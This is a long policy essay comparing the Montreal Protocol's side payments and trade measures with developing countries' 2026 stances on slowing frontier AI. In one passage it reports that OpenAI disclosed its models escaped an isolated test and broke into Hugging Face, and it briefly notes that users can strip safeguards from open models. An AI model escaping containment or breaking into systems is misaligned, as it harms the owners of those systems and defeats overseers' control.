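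Talbot reports in a 1992 law journal article, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, that fewer than one in ten Chinese families had a refrigerator. China had invested in twelve CFC plants to change that. India's CFC use was growing by 30 percent a year. The refrigerant CFC-11 cost about 50 cents a pound in 1987, while forecasters expected a leading substitute to cost $3 in 1994. Factories would also need new equipment.

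Both governments also thought rich countries should solve a problem they had caused. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) notes that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of its CFCs. A Chinese environmental official said his country would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that the call for modernization was "so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals. He did not doubt the danger, so better information alone would probably not have changed China's position.

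India's refusal was partly about growth and partly about sovereignty and administrative capacity. Officials feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, and some Indians called the treaty "green imperialism." According to Pfluger, two-thirds of the country's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were in small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all.

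### The grace period and the trade restrictions

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. The United Nations Environment Programme considers this perhaps the first use of the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

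The 0.3-kilogram ceiling was generous to India, which had about 870 million people and could have used roughly 260,000 tonnes a year, some 26 times what it produced in 1990. But any factory built during those ten years would face cuts afterwards. Talbot cites an estimate that world CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all joined and used their full allowance. So getting them to sign would not have protected the ozone layer unless they also had a reason to move straight to substitutes.

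The trade restrictions made staying out costly. Under the text reproduced in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-parties. They would then consider also banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

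These rules also reduced leakage, because a company that moved its CFC plant to a non-party could not sell the output back to members. The rules became more powerful with each new member, since every ratification closed another market to non-parties. By June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties accounted for over 90 percent of world production and consumption.

Even so, most developing countries were slow to join. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012) reports that fewer than 10 of more than 140 had ratified the treaty two years after its adoption. A list of contributions from June 1990 includes 23 developing-country parties that owed nothing, so that figure may be too low, or many countries may have joined soon afterwards. Mexico and Brazil were among the 23, and both had already begun to phase out CFCs. All 23 joined before a fund existed, although negotiators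 were already discussing one.

### The London bargain

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 to tighten the treaty, with China and India attending as non-parties. New measurements had shown that halving CFC use would not save the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates that newly industrializing countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase", and that the treaty would be meaningless without them.

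Until a few weeks earlier, the United States had wanted to help developing countries only through existing institutions and existing money. European governments favoured a new fund, and on 15 June the Bush administration agreed to one. It wanted good evidence that the chemicals caused the damage, strong evidence that the money would address the problem, and reasonable, predictable costs. It also worried that it would have to pay to address global warming next. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up the fund, accordingly states that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues.

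According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the Multilateral Fund would have $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties." The report does not name the countries, but Talbot says the extra money depended on China and India. The United States promised a quarter of the total, so its share would rise from $40 million to $60 million if both joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

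The Fund was to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. Contributions had to come on top of other aid. Seven developing and seven developed countries would run the Fund. If they could not reach consensus, a decision would need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group. This gave recipients much more power than they usually have over aid.

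The London Amendment also made developing countries' compliance depend on the help they received. A country that received too little money or technology could notify the other parties that it was unable to meet its obligations, and they could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider its case. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, countries without nuclear weapons have to keep their promise not to acquire them whether or not the nuclear powers disarm.

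The sharpest quarrel was over technology. India and China said money was not enough and that their joining would depend on access to CFC substitutes. Delegates from India, Malaysia and elsewhere accused the United States of "economic imperialism" for making them abandon CFC technology, which American companies had sold them, without guaranteeing a replacement. Chemical companies had spent heavily on research and would not give up their patents. The final text obliges parties to take every practicable step to transfer the best technology on fair terms, which is weaker than a duty to hand it over. Some Western companies also proposed joint ventures in India, and DuPont's conditions for one included keeping control of the technology.

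India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that her country's expected share of about $40 million was far short of conversion costs that might reach $600 million. Yet at the end of the meeting she said the new text met many of India's concerns and that she would recommend joining. The Chinese delegate made a similar promise. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The delegates also agreed to eliminate the main chemicals rather than just reduce them:

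| Chemical | Main uses | End date for industrial countries, as agreed in 1990 | End date with the ten-year delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CFCs | Refrigeration, foam, aerosols | 2000 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 2000, except essential uses | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, raw material for CFCs | 2000 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal and electronics | 2005 | 2015 |

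### Results and complaints

Developed countries had ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 1996, according to a press release carried by CSRwire. UNEP reports that by 2011 the parties together had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent. Developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 percent and had almost entirely given up CFCs. Every country has now joined the treaty.

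UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) shows that the Fund approved $4.28 billion for projects between 1991 and mid-2025. Completed projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. This total adds reductions in use to reductions in manufacture, so it probably counts some material twice. Even if the true figure is only 300,000 tonnes, the cost was around $14 per kilogram. The United States Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that protecting the ozone layer will bring $4.2 trillion in health benefits in the United States alone between 1990 and 2065, so paying for other countries to convert was a bargain for the donors.

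Recipients were less satisfied, at least at first. Around 1995, Down To Earth's *India's time threatens to run out* reported that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. That expectation was more than triple Gandhi's 1990 estimate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to donors' stinginess. Some money also came late. The Soviet Union was due to provide nearly 12 percent of the first fund but broke up in 1991, and several of its successor states fell behind on their payments.

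Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, also complained that a treaty meant to compensate India was protecting its foreign competitors, a problem more money would not have solved. India had four companies that made and exported CFCs, and other parties to the treaty had moved to outlaw their sales to other developing countries. Meanwhile, industrial countries could keep making up to 15 percent of their old output to supply those same markets.

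The dispute over money continues. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The parties approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026). They had agreed on nearly $1 billion in 2023. The Fund may be able to draw on savings, but even adding all of the roughly $594 million it had available in May 2025 would only just bring it to the low end of the estimate.

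### The Kigali Amendment

Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs too. China and India had bargained together since the treaty began, but this time they accepted different schedules. China and most developing countries were to freeze their use in 2024, and India and nine others, including Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia, in 2028. India's limits are also based on its use in 2024 to 2026 rather than 2020 to 2022, which gave its industry more time to grow first.

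*Growing Apart* (Yang 2023), which draws on interviews and observation at the treaty's meetings, attributes the split between China and India largely to what their industries sold and to whom. Chinese manufacturers exported chemicals and air conditioners to countries that were tightening their rules, so they had reason to adapt early. Indian manufacturers sold mostly at home and had less to gain. Yang also argues that China's government could go further than its companies wanted, while India's had to find a position that many interest groups could accept. Climate may also have mattered, because most of the countries on India's schedule are very hot and expect to need much more air conditioning.

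Both countries could apply to the same Fund, so an offer of money does not explain why they chose different dates, but it could help keep both in the agreement. The first results are good. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their first targets.

### Money, trade or substitutes?

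The timing suggests that money mattered a great deal to China and India. They had stayed out for almost three years under a treaty that already contained the grace period and the trade restrictions, and they agreed to join in the same week that the parties created the Fund. But 23 other developing countries had joined without it. Unlike Malta or the Maldives, China and India could hold out for payment because their future use of CFCs might have ruined the treaty.

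The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge. UNEP says that they undoubtedly helped to bring every country into the treaty, but no party ever had to enforce them, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed. In June 1990 most of the pressure was still to come, since the export ban would not begin until 1993 and the list of restricted products did not yet exist. Pfluger concludes that India joined both for the aid and because it feared sanctions. This seems plausible, though India probably had less to fear than China because it exported few goods that used CFCs.

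Differences between Chinese industries help to separate the effect of trade pressure from that of payment, at least on companies. Refrigerator manufacturers with large export sales needed to keep up with foreign markets. Foam manufacturers sold mainly to Chinese customers who weren't asking for a change, and Pfluger reports that in such industries the Fund's money provided the motive to convert. Trade pressure therefore seems to have worked where companies exported, and payment was needed where they did not. This explains China's compliance better than its government's decision to join.

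Neither money nor trade pressure would have achieved much without substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly supported global limits in 1986, before the treaty existed. The parties tightened controls as alternatives improved. In 1987 they would only freeze halon consumption because they thought halons essential, but in 1992 they agreed that developed countries would phase them out by 1994. The treaty also helped produce substitutes, because a legal deadline guaranteed a market to any company that invented one. Negotiators therefore need not wait until every substitute is ready.

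### Pfluger's case against using the treaty as a template

Pfluger, who taught at the United States Military Academy, argues that this combination of circumstances is unlikely to recur. Side payments worked because they came with a credible threat of sanctions, and because the two sides valued ozone protection so differently that one was willing to pay the other. The economic stakes were low, since industry was replacing one group of chemicals with another and consumers did not care which chemicals their refrigerators used as long as they worked. The science was fairly settled. And because every country had to phase out the chemicals completely, Pfluger says, countries did not argue over how to divide the remaining emissions, as they do with carbon dioxide.

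Pfluger's claim about dividing up emissions goes too far. Negotiators fought over the grace period and the allowance per person, which determined who could keep polluting and for how long. He also wrote before the Kigali Amendment, which extended the same arrangements to HFCs, chemicals that have no universal substitute. Some alternatives are patented, while others, such as propane and ammonia, are cheap but require redesigned equipment. The model can therefore apply more widely than he expected. Still, Kigali concerned many of the same companies and appliances as the original treaty, and it reduces HFCs without eliminating them, so it offers little evidence about technologies unrelated to cooling.

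### What a halt to research would lack

A company that gave up CFCs could go on selling refrigerators, but if a government halts a line of research, there may be no other way to get what the research was meant to produce. Sometimes there is a partial substitute. A country that gave up gene drives could spend more on bed nets and malaria drugs, and one that accepted a pause in frontier AI could still use existing models. But supporters of the research will say it was meant to do what existing tools cannot, and nobody can disprove that without doing the research.

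CFCs were also easy to count. Each country reports its production, imports and exports in tonnes, and most of the supply came from a small number of plants. Even secret production leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Research can't be measured in tonnes, though inspectors can count some of what it needs, such as high-security laboratories or the chips used to train large AI models. But Joy worried about technologies that require neither rare materials nor large plants. Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to research, because customs officers can stop a refrigerator much more easily than a file or a scientist's knowledge.

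The Bush administration was willing to pay to replace CFCs because the cost was limited. The Fund's staff could visit a factory, price the new equipment and pay enough to leave the owner about as well off as before. They later developed standard rates, and the Fund now pays up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs that a large manufacturer of household refrigerators eliminates, with more for small companies. By contrast, a government that gave up research could ask to be paid for a cure or an industrial boom that might never have come, and no engineer could verify the amount. Donors could still cover the measurable losses, as the Fund does when it pays for dismantled plants and displaced workers. Both sides could agree on the cost of closing a laboratory and supporting its staff for ten years, although that might be only a small part of what the government thought it was giving up.

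## What developing countries say about slowing AI

Nobody has yet asked developing countries to slow AI in the way that negotiators asked China and India to give up CFCs, with a treaty text, a timetable and an estimate of the cost. Governments have so far responded to a much vaguer idea. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down, or "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him but did not help to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

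The companies had reason to worry, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents, all milder measures than a slowdown. The day before, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes these events. It is a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that wants a halt to the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

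The companies did not specify how much slower development should be, how long the slowdown should last, or whether they would keep selling their existing models. A finance minister therefore could not have worked out the cost, so the replies below are best read as opening positions.

### The declaration from New Delhi

On 12 September the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi. They recognized that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). They also mentioned safety and security, but MK complained in an Indian newspaper column that they had offered no restraint on frontier development and had treated safety as one item in a list (*BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should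 not*, 2026).

The complaint is fair, but the omission is not a refusal. Diplomats usually negotiate such texts over months, and the companies' call had only just become news. Ten or so governments, including Russia's, also had to agree on every line. Nine days later two members of the group, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models, so they evidently did not think the New Delhi declaration committed them to oppose restraint.

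Governments outside BRICS are also enthusiastic about growth from AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), a text about making AI safe, describes it as one of the "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress" for its signatories' nations. If such hopes were enough to make a government refuse restraint, many rich countries would refuse too.

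### Nigeria and Argentina

Nigeria's reply is closest to what critics of technology bans predict. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the General Assembly on 24 September, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education, farming and economic productivity. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes this and the other General Assembly speeches discussed here.

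Shettima was rejecting an attitude, though, rather than a particular proposal. Nigeria has no company near the AI frontier, and the quoted passage doesn't rule out testing models before release or controlling what they may do in hospitals. Nigeria may well take the position on AI that the African Group took on gene drives, opposing a halt but accepting safety conditions.

President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulation itself. He said that letting governments control innovation in AI would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create." He promised not to regulate preemptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. His objection comes from distrust of government, which he would presumably still have if Argentina were rich, so it is weak evidence that poverty makes countries refuse restraint.

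A country with light rules and low taxes may also have an economic motive, because it could attract companies seeking to escape stricter rules elsewhere. It would gain more from this as other countries tightened their rules. Nigeria might accept a slowdown if it could still get the medical and farming tools it hopes for. A government that expected to profit from companies relocating would want to be paid for the investment it would lose, which could cost much more than providing those tools.

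### India's claim to build its own models

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that every country had a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including through "the development of its own models." He did not discuss how fast AI should be developed in the passage Jahangir and Hendrix quote. But the right he described includes building AI as well as using it, so it is directly relevant to any limit on training.

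Whether the two conflict depends on how negotiators write the limit. Indian developers are well behind the leading American and Chinese companies, so a rule that applied only to models more capable than today's best would leave them a lot of room, at least for some years. If the threshold never moved, however, they would eventually reach it and have to stop there, alongside companies that had arrived earlier and used the time to win customers. A temporary limit would be easier for India to accept than a permanent one, since it objected to a nuclear test ban that came after other countries had finished testing.

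The columnist MK sketched an agreement to slow AI that India could propose itself. Frontier companies would let independent evaluators examine their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree in advance on capability levels that would trigger more testing or a temporary halt. The agreement would have a fixed review date, and in return India would ask for wider access to AI, public computing and systems in local languages. Without these, MK argued, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy." This is one journalist's opinion, and MK concedes that the Indian government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

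### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan addressed pacing more directly. Foreign Minister Mohammad Ishaq Dar told the Security Council that his country took calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access. Jahangir and Hendrix describe Pakistan as backing the calls, which is a little stronger than what Dar said.

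His condition would rule out some kinds of slowdown more clearly than others. If every company stopped training more capable models, the leaders would have nothing new to withhold. But if they kept training at full speed and only delayed release, they could use the new models in their own research and offices, or share them with chosen customers, while everyone else waited. That would slow down Pakistan but not California. A rule that requires testing before release could have the same effect if it doesn't cover internal use, even though its purpose is only to protect the public.

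### Demands for a voice or for access

Other governments spoke mainly about who would write the rules and who would get the technology. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide.

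The Democratic Republic of Congo asked for both help building AI capacity and a say in AI standards. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka warned against an "intelligence divide" and supported a proposed fund to build poorer countries' capacity. Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. She also objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not adequately helped write.

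Suminwa and Lamola linked AI to their countries' minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and South Africa wants to process more of its ores at home. The two seem to be suggesting that Africa already supplies part of what the AI industry needs and should get more than raw-material prices for it. Their complaint is about how the gains from AI are divided, and it would apply whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.

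Giving developing countries a seat in the negotiations requires rich countries to give up some control but spend little money, while affordable computing for Bangladesh would be expensive and could take years. Neither demand requires frontier AI to keep advancing at its present speed. Rahman could get much of what he asked for from existing models.

### Who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for governments to sign, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It starts from the premise that AI must remain under human control. It calls for mandatory testing before models are deployed, and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise. United Nations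 members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of those countries belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which also signed, are outside the group, but the International Monetary Fund classes them as emerging or developing economies. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye urged countries to go further and agree on a United Nations convention on AI.

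The United States and China were not among the signatories, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that by 20 November the signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission.

The text contains no moratorium or speed limit, so it would be wrong to count these governments as supporters of pacing. Mandatory testing is still a form of restraint, though, and could delay a dangerous model for a long time. The signatories also attached a condition much like Pakistan's, that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

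Kenya gave up very little by signing, because it has no frontier developer and the duties in the text fall mostly on companies in other countries. Its signature resembles the votes that developing countries without nuclear weapons cast for the treaty banning them. The Emirates' signature is more informative, because the country trains its own models and is spending heavily on data centres, so mandatory testing might constrain its own companies.

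### Geneva in July and Bridgetown in November

The governments' September speeches continued a discussion begun at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly created this forum in 2025, along with a scientific panel to supply it with evidence. More than 3,000 people attended, and 163 countries sent delegations. The dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its co-chairs wrote a summary of the discussion. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

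The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) gives a fuller account of what many developing countries want than most of the September speeches do. It describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The Centre wants these countries to have an equal voice, and it wants technology transfer to be compulsory. It also proposes treating the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that countries can control how companies collect it and share in the proceeds.

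The statement does not mention pacing, but the Centre delivered it two months before Amodei's call. It includes requests for help with testing and verifying AI systems and for a part in setting safety standards. These requests overlap with the Finnish and Norwegian call, although very different concerns motivated the two texts.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's mission at the United Nations, helped create the dialogue and the panel. He told Stokel-Walker that technology companies kept asking governments to work together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the United Nations discussed it. Despite their sudden interest, he did not expect much change in the short run. Governments could strengthen the two bodies when they review them in 2027 or 2028, and any member state can put a resolution to the General Assembly before then.

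On 23 November Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society took part (Tan 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Mottley argued there that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that could not understand and regulate AI could not protect its people. Before the summit, the United Nations technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures that give this argument some support: high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six.

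The organizers had not planned to negotiate a text. The summit issued a "Call to Action" that urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports a proposal for shared regional pools of AI processors. Mottley said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, took this as a sign that the summit had listened to the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026).

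Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported his warning that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to carry this out. Gill had already described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation, so a government could support it and still oppose slowing frontier AI development.

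### What each government might accept

The last column of this table is an inference from the governments' 2026 statements, and none of these governments has promised to accept the terms that column describes.

| Government | Position on slowing or controlling frontier AI | What it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Signed the call for mandatory testing, which does not mention pacing | Testing before release and talks on an international institution |
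| Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously | A slowdown that does not let a few countries or companies control access |
| Barbados | Wants human control of frontier AI, with no stated view on pacing | Rules it has helped to write, with help to test models itself |
| Bangladesh, DR Congo | No stated view on pacing | Rules that come with technology, training and a say |
| India | No stated view on pacing, but claims a right to build models | A temporary limit that leaves it room to catch up |
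| Nigeria | Rejects policy based on fear | Possibly safety conditions, probably not a halt |
| Argentina | Rejects preemptive regulation | Very little before harm has occurred |

Many entries record no stated view, and hardly any governments have endorsed or opposed a pause. Their silence is weak evidence of support or opposition while the proposal has no text. Speeches to the General Assembly are short and have to cover wars, debt and the climate as well as AI. Some foreign ministries probably had no official who had studied pacing by late September.

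Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. By November, 161 of the 193 member states had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Some may have objections, but others may be waiting to see what the United States and China do, or may not have got round to signing.

Only three developing countries in the table took a clear position. Pakistan was open to pacing on a condition, while Nigeria and Argentina were hostile to the thinking behind it. Jahangir and Hendrix were selecting notable remarks from a week of speeches, so these three governments are not a fair sample of the Group of 77. Governments that took no clear position may still object, because objections often appear only when negotiators propose a definite limit and someone calculates its cost.

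### Why governments fear being shut out

Dar's remark about gatekeeping reflects recent experience. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have extended controls to nearly the whole world, giving 18 close partners almost free access to American chips and setting quotas for most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. No member of the Group of 77 was among the 18. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it, but governments facing quotas had already seen that Washington did not count them among its close partners.

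The United States can also withhold models. On 12 June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Anyone planning to run a public service on an American model would have seen that they could quickly lose access to it.

That same month the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, describes the idea as limiting access as well as offering it. A government with close ties to Washington might welcome the arrangement, but one that trades heavily with China or votes against the United States at the United Nations would have reason to doubt that it would qualify.

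Suppliers may have good reasons for such limits. A model that can break into a company's computers is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government worried about this will want to know who the customers are. But a limit that protects the public can also preserve the supplier's advantage, and an excluded country has no easy way to tell which motive was stronger.

None of these restrictions required a pacing agreement. The United States imposed its controls alone and could do so again while frontier AI development continued at full speed. Refusing pacing would therefore not protect a country from exclusion, and the country could lose a chance to bargain for guaranteed access. On this view, Pakistan's response, which was open to pacing but set a condition about access, makes more sense than a flat refusal would.

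### China's competing offer

China usually speaks alongside the Group of 77, but its positions are a poor guide to what the other members want from AI. Unlike Bangladesh, China has companies near the frontier that would have to slow down under a serious pacing agreement. It also hopes to supply AI to much of the developing world, so its support for open access serves its own companies as well as its partners.

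On 17 June, as the G7 summit was ending, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organization open to every country. China had first proposed such a body in 2025. Stan contrasts China's offer of cheap or free models with the discussion of trusted partners. At the BRICS summit in September, President Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI and large language models.

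The offer of open models is attractive because nobody can take a model back once a ministry has downloaded it, whereas an American company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet. Having its own copy protects the ministry from sudden exclusion much better than a promise of trusted-partner status would. The ministry can also adapt the model to a local language without asking permission.

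Downloading a Chinese model does not make the ministry independent, however. Running a large model takes chips and reliable electricity, and Africa has only about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models once they had won enough customers. The ministry would keep the models it had downloaded, but they would soon be out of date.

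Open models would be a difficult subject in any talks about restraint. A company that publishes one cannot recall it after finding a dangerous flaw, and users can remove its safeguards. Negotiators might therefore want to ban the open release of models above some level of capability. Many developing countries would see such a ban as the gatekeeping Pakistan warned about, and China could present itself as their defender while protecting its own exports. Slowing the development of the most advanced models without restricting existing open ones would be much less contentious.

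### Four types of country

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that developing countries are too different to form a united "third pole" between the leading powers in the near future. They sort the countries into four types by what each can do and what its government wants. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance competing sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape rules of their own. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean work mainly through regional and international bodies.

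They put capability first because it limits the choices a government can make. They expect loose cooperation on particular subjects, such as cheaper computing, open models and data in local languages. The demands governments made in September fit that prediction quite well.

The types are much less useful for predicting who will accept restraint. The Emirates and India both belong to the type that wants to shape its own rules, but the Emirates signed the Finnish and Norwegian call and India was not among the first signatories. Kenya also signed the call, while Nigeria warned against paranoia. The typology puts Barbados among the countries with the least influence, yet it co-hosted a summit on AI safety. Cai and Guan published their report in July, before any of this happened, and were explaining approaches to AI governance in general, so it is not surprising that they missed a division over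 pacing. They also write from inside a frontier power and credit China with having "pioneered" guidance for global AI governance.

### Civil society and public opinion

Before the Geneva dialogue, two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a much angrier statement than any government did. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for extending colonial patterns of development. It calls for an end to the extraction of labour, minerals, water and data from poorer countries, for publicly owned computing, and for the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to apply to AI. Its five headline demands do not include slowing frontier AI development, but they would have governments restrain companies far more than the BRICS declaration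 does. The campaigners also treat Chinese companies as part of the problem, which BRICS governments have reason to avoid because China is a member.

Other groups want to halt particular uses of AI. In Brazil, the campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights") has demanded a ban on facial recognition in policing since 2022, and in India the Internet Freedom Foundation has campaigned against similar systems. Both want to stop their own governments from using a technology that already exists. A government may therefore reject foreign limits on AI in the name of development while some of its citizens ask for stricter limits at home.

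Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights campaigner, doubts that developing countries control the pace of AI development. She told Stokel-Walker that only "a handful of AI companies" and their host governments could slow it. She thought the United Nations could at least make sure that the rest of the world was more than a place for others to compete.

Surveys find more enthusiasm among the general public. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) says developing countries hope to skip whole stages of technological development, which is likely one reason for the difference. Official forecasts for such rapid progress are mixed. The World Bank thinks countries could achieve a century's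 worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. According to Dunya News, the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4 percent a year.

The Ipsos result is a poor measure of support for a slowdown. Someone in Jakarta can be excited about using AI and still want companies to test the next model properly. Ipsos also conducts most surveys of this kind online, and cautions that its respondents in many developing countries are richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. In the poorest countries most people are not online, so their governments speak about AI for people whom few pollsters have asked.

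## Whose refusal can defeat an agreement

Nigeria's government spoke against AI policy based on fear, but an agreement to slow frontier AI could work almost as well without Nigeria as with it. Nigeria's refusal would matter only if the country could block the agreement's adoption, build the dangerous systems itself, host companies trying to escape the limits, or give a more capable state a reason to stay out. These powers are spread across different countries, and negotiators can guard against some of them fairly easily.

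### How a refusal does damage

Any member of a forum that works by consensus can block a text, which helps to explain the compromise over gene drives. But the other governments can avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. The United States and China could sign a treaty on training frontier models without other countries' consent. The treaty would lack the authority of a text adopted by the whole United Nations, and the two governments would probably find it harder to persuade other countries to follow the rules.

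A country can stay out of an agreement and continue the work only if it is capable of doing that work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough 2025 figures suggest that a treaty between the United States and China would gain some time even if every other country refused it.

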